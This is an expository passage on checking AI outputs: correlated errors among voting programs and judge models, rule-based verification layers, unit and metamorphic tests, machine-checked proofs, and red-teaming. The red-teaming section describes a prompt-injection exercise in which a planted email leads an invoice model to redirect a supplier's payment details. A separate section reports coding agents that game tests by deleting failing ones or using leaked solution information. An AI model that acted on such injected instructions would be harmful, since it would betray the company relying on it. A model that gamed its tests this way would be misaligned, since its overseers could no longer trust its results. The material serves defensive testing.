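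Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. A developer who could identify one of those wouldn't need a vote, but the 200 acceptance tests didn't distinguish them from the rest. Compared with picking a version at random, voting raised the chance of getting a program with no observed failures from 56% to 68%.

One specification may be unusual, so a broader test is useful. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. For each group of programs they calculated

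share of gain realised = (vote − average member) / (vote if independent − average member)

where each term is the probability of passing every test. Votes among three programs realised 43% of the gain that independence would have given, and votes among five realised 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Asking the same model again is therefore a weak form of cross-checking, even when the code looks different. In absolute terms, reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote among five.

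Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most contained the same mistake, which was to rely on totals such as the dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Two programs that fail on different tests may therefore have the same flaw.

The calculation treats every test of the same type as equally hard, so some of the missing gain must come from difficult tests rather than shared flaws. This matters little to a developer relying on the vote, because the programs fail together either way. A bigger limitation is that the study left out the largest frontier models, so its percentages may not hold for the strongest coding agents now in use.

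### When the second opinion is a judge model

Many outputs can't be checked by majority vote. Two good answers to a customer's question will differ in wording, so developers often ask a judge model to grade them. The judge's mistakes may be correlated with those of the model it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options.

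Some of that excess comes from wrong options that would tempt anyone. Mistakes in the answer key can also contribute, because two good models will then agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. In both cases, the agreement is no more useful to a developer. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even across companies, so the mistakes that better models still make may be harder for another good model to catch.

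Kim and colleagues then let one model's answers serve as the answer key for the others, and found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. The reason is easy to see once the judge's errors are split in two:

judged score − true score = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

The judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the model, and rejects a correct answer when it gets the question wrong itself. In the table's example, the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. When the judge and the model are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time.

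| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge both right | 55 | 76 |
| Model right, judge wrong | 5 | 14 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | about 4 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | about 80 |

The true gap is 30 points, but the judge measures it as about 16. A developer who upgrades to a better model but keeps the old judge could easily conclude that the upgrade wasn't worth it.

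This applies most directly to a judge that works from its own knowledge. The judge in T-Tech's tests could also use retrieved evidence, which it compared with the answers. But the support model used the same evidence, and the judge could misinterpret it in the same way.

Judge models have other biases that have little to do with the subject. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite earlier findings that judges favour answers that appear in a certain position, are a certain length or were written by the judge itself. A developer can reduce position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and ignoring verdicts that change. Telling the judge to be fair isn't enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, told nine judges to be fair, and all of them still leaned towards the answer labelled A. Such biases matter wherever a model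 does the scoring, including when it decides whether a red-team attack succeeded.

### How much a panel of judges adds

A panel seems like the obvious remedy for one judge's quirks. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven companies. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Ground truth was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli then converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of *effective votes*:

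effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of φ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

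People often disagree about these sentences, so a judge marked "wrong" may only have sided with a large minority. That can't fully explain the result, because the nine judges were worth 2.0 effective votes on a different test, in which they chose the better of two answers and the right choice was fixed in advance. Panels of people did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, although Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels at random from the pooled answers rather than following ten actual people.

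Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with two *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Some of this agreement may reflect a shared misunderstanding of how strict the human raters meant to be, but that is still a shared error. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The decision models were still useful because the language models cost at least 16 times as much and were often no more accurate.

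### Why a vote can beat its average member and lose to its best

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Their average accuracy was 0.746. A vote among all fifteen scored 0.843, higher than eleven of the models scored individually, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 by itself.

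A majority vote among models is more accurate than the average member because the models often make different mistakes, so a model that is wrong is often outnumbered by models that are right. The vote can still be less accurate than the best member, because the best model is outvoted whenever it is right and most of the others share a mistake. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is above the models' average of 76.7% but below the best model's 90%. If the two weaker models always make the same mistakes, they decide every vote and accuracy falls to 70%.

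So a small vote can be less accurate than its best model when the models differ in accuracy, even if their errors are independent. That doesn't fully explain the fifteen-model result on the Colombian test, where the vote would have scored about 98% if the models had made independent errors at their average accuracy. It fell short because the models shared errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

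At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a better way of combining the models' answers might improve accuracy. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any method that has to return one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, can be right at most 1 − β of the time, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Across 67 models and 330 competition mathematics problems, β was 5.2%. Because that is only 17 problems, the true figure could plausibly lie between 3% and 8%.

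Developers can't work out β, the rate at which all the models fail together, from how strongly pairs of models' errors correlate. If three models each fail on half the questions and no pair's errors are correlated, all three could fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In Chen's data, a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

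Even the improvement possible below the ceiling is hard to achieve, because something has to recognise which model is right. Chen tested several methods of choosing a model from the wording of a question, using a smaller pool of 15 models. They did almost no better than always using the best model. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar result with code. Their best pair of models scored 0.97, while the stronger of the two scored 0.98 alone.

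However, a developer needs labelled questions to identify the best model, and anyone who has a few hundred should probably do that and use the model they find. Without any, a developer choosing at random from the fifteen models in the Colombian test could expect to score 0.746, and would do better to take the vote.

### Contradictions that reveal a shared error

A developer doesn't have to turn several opinions into one answer. The second model can act as an alarm, with every disagreement going to a person. Such an alarm stays silent when both models accept the same false claim, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call *false agreement*. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

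false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the addition from correlation. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, both accept 3.7% of them. The second model catches 63% of the first one's errors, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would lower the share of false claims that both accept to 2.8%. Halving the second model's error rate would lower it to about 2.5% with the correlation still at 0.3, so making the checker more accurate can help more than making its errors less correlated with the first model's.

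Measuring false agreement normally requires ground truth. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without ground truth by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. For example, they can ask whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the check works without knowing which. If two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted the same false one.

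Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true one. The contradiction test finds those 6. In the other 4, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. That model's answers are consistent, just as a correct model's would be, so the test can't count these pairs as shared errors.

This blind spot can be large. When Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. It would catch fewer in models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the models a developer would most want to use. A low count of contradictions is therefore weak evidence that two models share few errors. The method also fails if someone mistakenly writes a pair in which both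 statements are true or both are false.

### What makes a check more independent

Several of these studies varied one feature of the checks at a time. For Nogueira and colleagues, the table shows the share of the possible gain that a three-program vote achieved, first when that feature was the same for all three programs and then when it differed among them.

| What changed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
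| Prompt wording | Nogueira and colleagues | 41% to 44% |
| Prompt wording | Kohli | No real change from 2.2 effective votes |
| Reasoning before answering | Kohli | Effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9 |
| Programming language | Nogueira and colleagues | 37% to 44% |
| Model | Nogueira and colleagues | 27% to 44% |
| Model family | Gorbett and colleagues | Error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% |

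Rewording the prompt is easy but adds very little independent evidence. Using a different model helps more, but choosing one from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. In Kohli's panel, the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different companies.

Bigger changes, such as checking against different evidence, should help more, though this view rests more on reasoning and individual examples than on measurements like those above. If the company's documents still list last year's bonus, a second model that reads them will confirm the outdated figure. Checking the record of what the company actually paid customers this month may reveal the error, but that record isn't independent either if someone copied its amounts from the same document.

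A check can also use a different method. For the circle problem, a slow program that tries thousands of possible centres would handle obtuse triangles correctly, because it doesn't use the formula that led the agents to the wrong answer. Some outputs need no second opinion, because a developer can run a program's tests or check a proof by machine.

Finally, the checks can start from different specifications. Every version written from one specification inherits its mistakes and ambiguities. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to an instruction about angles that two programs could reasonably carry out differently, producing different results in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that dealt with this by comparing two independently written specifications before programming began. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, each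 in a different language, and Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax. A support team could try something similar by asking two people to list separately what a good answer must contain. If their lists differ, the requirement probably needs revision.

### Measuring independence on the model's own errors

A developer can measure how much a second opinion adds by counting how many of the model's errors the checker misses in a sample with known answers. The checker's overall accuracy won't show this. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a checker gives the right verdict on 95% of all the answers. If the checker's mistakes were independent of the model's, it would miss two or three of the 50 errors. But a checker with the same accuracy could also miss 20 of them and raise 30 false alarms, which makes 50 wrong verdicts in 1,000. It would then catch only 60%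 of the errors, so c in the cost rule would be 60%.

Developers who test a checker with planted errors should take those errors from real outputs that turned out to be wrong. A person who invents 100 mistakes will tend to invent obvious ones, and a judge model may catch nearly all of them. The model's own errors are plausible enough that a language model produced them, so the judge, which is also a language model, is more likely to miss them. Testing with invented errors will therefore make the checker look better than it is.

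## Checking outputs with rules, tests and machine-checked proofs

A short program that adds up an invoice isn't trained on text, so unlike a judge model, it can't have picked up the same mistakes as the model it checks. But it checks only what its author thought to include.

SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, one of 57 entries in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends placing a check like this between a model and anything that acts on its outputs. The *independent verification layer* must not share code, weights or runtime dependencies (other software a program needs while it runs) with the model. It can consist of fixed rules, a smaller model trained to spot anomalies, or both. It checks whether each output is correctly formatted, has plausible values, complies with company policy and is consistent with the input.

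### A verification layer for invoices

Suppose a company uses a model to read scanned invoices and pass the details to its payment system. One invoice lists 12 chairs at €85 each and 3 desks at €240 each. The chairs cost €1,020 and the desks €720, which makes €1,740 before tax. Tax at 20% adds €348, so the total is €2,088. The developer might start with these rules:

| Kind of check | Rule |
|---|---|
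| Format | The supplier, date, line items, tax, total and bank account are all present, and the amounts are numbers |
| Plausibility | The date exists and isn't in the future; the line items and tax add up to the total |
| Policy | The supplier is on the approved list, the bank account matches the company's records, and nobody has paid this invoice before |
| Consistency with the input | The total also appears in the text that a separate text-recognition program extracts from the scan |

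If the model swaps two digits and gives the total as €2,808, the addition rule stops the payment. But the model may also misread 12 chairs as 17 and then write the other figures to fit: €1,445 for the chairs, €2,165 before tax and €2,598 in total. These figures add up, so the addition rule misses the error, but the consistency rule catches it because €2,598 appears nowhere on the page.

A wrong date can get past all of these rules. Suppose a supplier dates the invoice 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March, and the model reads it as 3 April. By the summer, both dates are in the past, and both match the digits on the page. A company that pays 30 days after the invoice date would pay a month late. The developer could add a rule for each supplier's date format, but only after someone has thought of the problem.

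Rules can also be too strict. A supplier who sells three items at €10.03 each and rounds the 20% tax on each one will charge €6.03 in tax. A program that rounds only the total tax gets €6.02. A rule that requires an exact match would reject this invoice even if the model read it correctly, so the rule should allow a difference of a few cents.

A separate component can still fail on the same inputs as the model, so SE-ML overstates its independence in saying that it "does not share failure modes with the model itself". Separate software prevents a single bug from disabling both, but a coffee stain over a digit can cause both the model and the text-recognition program to misread it. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs similarly failed on the same cases. The addition rule is less vulnerable to the stain because the other figures on the page determine what the hidden digit must be.

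### When the check itself fails

SE-ML recommends logging every verdict, pass or fail, with the input, the output, the model version and the time. Developers can use the log to find faults in the checks as well as in the model. If rejections jump from 3% to 9% on the day of a model update, the new model is the likely cause. If they fall to zero, the rules may have stopped working, perhaps because someone renamed a field and a rule now compares two blanks. Developers can test for this by regularly submitting an invoice with a total known to be wrong and confirming that the checks reject it.

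The layer can also crash, and SE-ML's entry doesn't discuss what should happen then. A layer that *fails closed* holds every output until the check is running again, while one that *fails open* lets outputs through unchecked. The better choice depends on how much a delay would cost. In the earlier example with 2% errors, checking gained about $45 per output, so holding an output is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. Most invoices can wait a day, but a sepsis alert is urgent, so if its format check crashes, the alert should still reach the nurse, with a note that it hasn't been checked.

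### Tests that run the output

When the output is a program, a developer can check it by running it. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the invoice adder, a test might supply €1,020 and €720 and check that the total is €1,740.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, grades models this way. It has 500 problems from public Python projects, each based on a real report of a bug or a missing feature. The model is given the report and the code, but not the tests, and has to change the code to resolve the report. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which shows that the change hasn't broken something else.

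*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a security fix can pass all the existing tests and still leave the flaw in place, because those tests may not check what the fix was supposed to achieve.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the audited problems.

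In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the task. One task description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

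The audit concentrated on problems that a strong model had struggled with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it does mean that about 82 problems were flawed, or at least 16% of the 500. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure real improvement. These flaws remained even though OpenAI had created the benchmark by having three experts examine each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out flawed ones.

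Some models passed the flawed tests anyway, because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Because of this data leakage, a higher score could mean that a model had memorized more of the benchmark.

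OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% were sound, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes may reflect leaked answers or good guesses about what the tests required. Weak tests could explain others, since for 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem human reviewers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass.

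A developer who audits only failures will find tests that are too strict but miss many that are too weak. The first audit had this limitation because it left out the problems that o3 reliably passed. A sample of the passing programs is therefore worth reading too.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A coding agent that can see or change its tests may be able to pass them without doing the task correctly, for example by deleting a test that fails. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this behaviour by giving agents tests that contradict the task. If an invoice program is supposed to include tax, for example, the test might pass only if the total excludes tax. An agent that follows the instructions will fail, so an agent's pass rate shows how often it puts the test above the instructions.

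Shortcuts are common on ordinary benchmarks as well. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) examined how often coding agents tried to use information that gave away the solution. With a standard prompt, every model tested tried this in more than half of its runs. When instructed to solve the problem independently, the models tried it in only a small minority of runs, and their performance didn't always drop. So some agents had taken shortcuts on problems they could have solved without them. A judge model identified the attempts, and human reviewers agreed with about 88% of its verdicts.

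An instruction helps, but keeping the check out of the agent's reach is safer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) checks whether an agent succeeded by recomputing the answer out of the agent's sight. A product team can do something similar by running a second set of tests on a separate machine. Hidden tests have to match the written task closely, because an agent that can't see them won't know that one requires a function called `get_annotation` unless the task says so.

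### Testing without a known answer

Unit tests need an expected result, and often nobody has one. A company may have a million scanned invoices and correct readings for only a few hundred of them. In 1998 the computer scientist T.Y. Chen and colleagues proposed *metamorphic testing*, which compares a system's answers to related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines such a test by two relations. For a system f and two inputs x₁ and x₂,

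if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) holds, then Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)) should hold

Here Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation expected between the outputs. The test reports a fault when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ doesn't. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" shouldn't change the label.

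For the invoice model, the developer could tilt each scan by one degree and require the same total. Other changes to the input should change the output in a known way. For example, doubling every quantity on a printed test invoice should double the amount before tax. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that a developer has to define each relation only once and can then apply it to any number of inputs. Meta, NASA and Google have all used the method.

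Suppose the developer tests 100 invoices and the model gives a different total for 8 of them when the scan is tilted. At least one of the two answers for each of those 8 invoices must be wrong, but the model may have given the same wrong total twice for some of the other 92. Similarly, a model that labels every review as positive passes the synonym test because its answer never changes. The method can also raise false alarms if a change matters more than expected, for instance when tilting the scan cuts off the last digit of the total.

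### Proofs that a computer can check

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Suppose the invoice adder counts in cents and stores its result as a signed 32-bit integer, a common format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. It will work on invoices up to about €21.5 million and give wrong totals above that. A thousand tests on ordinary invoices wouldn't reveal the problem.

*Formal verification* covers every input by proving a mathematical statement about the program. It has three parts:

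1. The *specification* states what should be true, for example that for every list of amounts, the program returns their exact sum.
2. The *proof* derives that statement, step by step, from the program's code and from definitions of what each instruction does.
3. The *proof checker* is a program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

No valid proof exists for the faulty adder, because the statement is false for large amounts. Anyone trying to write one would get stuck on those amounts, which is why formal verification often uncovers bugs.

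A program checks a machine-checked proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. The checker is small enough for people to examine carefully, even if the proofs aren't. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are an unusually good task for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days in Lean, a language for such proofs.

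### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the startup Theorem used Claude to prove safety properties of 123 open-source *libraries*, which are collections of code that other programs use. The results appear in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. The libraries are all part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that *fuzzes* software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

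Each fuzz test already contained a small program that feeds an input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result into a specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specification requires the program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these programs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker accepted them. The work took a few weeks.

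Some of the libraries had bugs that made the specification false, so Claude had to fix them before it could prove anything. For those libraries, the guarantee applies only to the repaired version. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that there were hundreds of these bugs and that fuzzing had missed them.

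People usually compare this work with an older project, seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. A few weeks for 123 libraries is far less effort, but the new proofs show only that the programs don't crash, while the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says. A library that returned the wrong answer every time could still pass the new checks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

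The proofs also apply to a simplified setting, in which programs do one thing at a time, have all their code in a single file and run on RISC-V, a type of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load part of the code separately. Leip's team is working on x86, which is harder. A routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that the team had to analyse. The team's first published proof still assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory.

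### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't detect whether a specification matches what its author meant. Suppose the specification for the invoice model's output requires only that the total equal the sum of the line items. A program that ignores the invoice and always returns no items and a total of zero would meet it.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which researchers gave a model a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", and asked it to write the step in Lean. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 × 3^x. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of the statements that an agent wrote were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the intended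 meaning.

A proof can also be about the wrong program. If a model translates software into a language such as Lean and proves something about the translation, the proof applies to the original software only if the translation is accurate. Tolmach and Klaus report that when leading models wrote formal descriptions of real systems, nearly all the descriptions were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on matching the actual code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by working directly on the compiled programs.

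Another remedy is to test the translation before proving anything about it. For *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate parts of the standard Python software into Lean, function by function. They compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. The project has covered 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

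People still have to read the specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing the definitions and statements for people to check took more human effort than the proofs did. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property they proved and their assumptions. The distinction matters to users because formally verified software can still fail. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes how a bug in an internal component made a formally verified encryption library from the company Cryspen produce wrong outputs. A week after that criticism appeared, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that Cryspen was revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely.

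Much of what models do can't be proved correct because nobody can define mathematically what it means to read a smudged scan correctly, for example, or to give a customer a helpful answer. But a developer can prove things about the ordinary software around the model. The invoice company could prove that its payment program never sends more than €50,000 without a manager's approval. That guarantee would hold for every possible model output, including wrong ones.

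## Red-teaming: trying to break one's own model

The invoice company's proof rules out an unapproved payment of €60,000, whatever the model outputs, but not a payment of €2,088 to the wrong bank account. The company has to try to cause a misdirected payment itself to find out whether somebody else could.

In *red-teaming*, testers look for failures by acting as an adversary or a careless user. They choose inputs that might cause a failure and change their approach when those inputs don't. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote a 2023 US executive order that defined the practice as organised testing to uncover an AI system's flaws and weak points. Under the order, flaws included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse.

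Practitioners differ on what counts as red-teaming. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks to find technical risks, while a risk manager described advance testing to keep a model from producing harmful content. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) treats red-teaming as one form of audit. The table uses the invoice company to show a workable way to separate red-teaming from three related practices.

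| Practice | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | How often does the model get a fixed set of tasks right? | Run the same 500 invoices through every new version and count the correct totals |
| Red-teaming | Can someone make the system do harm, and how? | Play a dishonest supplier and try to redirect a payment |
| Penetration testing | Can an intruder get into the company's computers? | Look for outdated software on the server that stores the scans |
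| Audit | Did the company do what it undertook to do? | Check past payments against the rule that a manager approves anything over €50,000 |

Testing two versions of the model on the same 500 invoices allows a fair comparison. Red-teamers give up that comparison so they can follow promising leads. Red-teaming is closer to penetration testing, since an attacker doesn't care whether the weak point is in the model or the server.

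Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly red-team systems they have already built. Red-teaming began as a way of criticising a plan before anyone carried it out, and the researchers think developers lose much of its value by waiting for a finished model.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the invoice company also uses its model to read suppliers' emails and keep their contact details up to date. The model has passed separate tests for invoices and emails. Before release, a small team tries to make it fail when it does both tasks together.

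The team first chooses a harm and an actor. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the harm and working backwards to how someone could cause it, because testers who start from a favourite attack may find problems that hardly matter. Here the harm is a payment to a fraudster, and the actor is a stranger who knows the name of a real supplier.

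Next, the team decides what the tester may control. The stranger can send emails but can't log in to the company's systems or edit the model's instructions. Security engineers call such a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities a *threat model*. The stranger's most likely method is *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or web page, to divert it from its user's task.

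Testers who have more power than a real attacker will find failures that may never happen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which entrants could alter one item that an AI agent would read. They could also see the agent's conversation up to that point, which an outsider usually couldn't. The organisers therefore treat their results as an upper limit for single-step attacks. The competition didn't cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

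The team then defines success before anyone attempts an attack. An attack succeeds if a new bank account appears in a supplier's record without an employee's approval, which a program can check. If the criterion were just that the model "was fooled", the testers would have to decide afterwards what that meant, and they might interpret it in their own favor. Most of the competition's scenarios had two conditions for success. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether the agent's final reply concealed it, since a user who notices the problem can still react.

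The testers then write ten cover stories for the attack and try each one 20 times, because the model may respond differently to the same email. Six of the 200 attempts succeed, all with the same two stories. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the intended failure, is 3%. The explanation is more useful than the rate: the company's verification layer compares the bank account on each invoice with the supplier's record, but the model can now edit that record, so a false invoice would pass every rule.

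The company could train the model to be more suspicious. A surer fix is to take away its permission to change account numbers and have an employee phone the supplier instead. All 200 old attempts then fail because the model can no longer change account numbers. But the testers also design new attempts to get around the fix, and in one of them the model changes the supplier's phone number, so the employee would call the fraudster. The company stops the model from changing phone numbers too. It also sends some genuine requests, such as a change of postal address, to confirm that the model still does its job.

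The last step is to keep every successful attack as a permanent test for future versions. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations. Red-teamers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, and OpenAI used their data to build a test of whether the model keeps to its approved voice.

A permanent test can show that an old weakness hasn't returned, but defences look stronger than they are when developers test them only on a fixed set of attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most successful attack against each of several defences for a small model. On average, these attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when they were fixed in advance and 41.8% when the attacker could watch the results and revise. Some of that rise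 may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 selected as vulnerable.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's red team tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each case under five headings: the system, the actor, the methods (security engineers call these tactics, techniques and procedures), the weakness and the impact. The table applies these headings to two of their examples.

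| Heading | Email assistant | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | A model that makes pictures from descriptions |
| Actor | A scammer | An ordinary user |
| Methods | Send an email containing hidden instructions | Describe people at work without giving their gender |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | The model is biased |
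| Impact | The user receives a malicious link | The pictures reinforce stereotypes |

The email assistant is hypothetical, but the image generator was a real case. The team wrote descriptions of people such as a secretary and a boss, generated 50 pictures from each description and labelled the genders by hand. They needed many pictures because one male boss is no evidence of bias, while 48 out of 50 would be. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the pictures but no totals, so the case illustrates the method but not the size of the bias.

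The descriptions given to the image generator weren't attacks, and an ordinary user could have typed them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when the user wasn't trying to cause it, and that safety research gives too little attention to such accidents. Accidents matter for the invoice company too, where honest suppliers who word their emails badly may cause problems more often than fraudsters do.

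The team drew eight lessons from its work:

1. Testers should understand what a system can do and where people will use it. A model too small to read encoded text needs no test with encoded text, and a model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model writing stories.
2. Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Some researchers search for attacks by calculating how each change to an input affects the model's output, but this usually requires full access to the model. Real attackers tend to write prompts by hand and to combine weaknesses in several parts of a product.
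3. Red-teaming differs from safety benchmarking, because a benchmark measures harms that someone has already defined.
4. Automation helps testers cover more ground. Microsoft's free toolkit, PyRIT, produces variations on a prompt, runs known attacks and scores the answers.
5. Human judgement is still crucial, especially in specialised subjects, unfamiliar cultures and emotional conversations.
6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure. After finding one harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would recur, what caused it or whether other people would consider it harmful.
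7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones. In one product the team found an outdated video component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources, a weakness that had nothing to do with the model.
8. The work will never be complete. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

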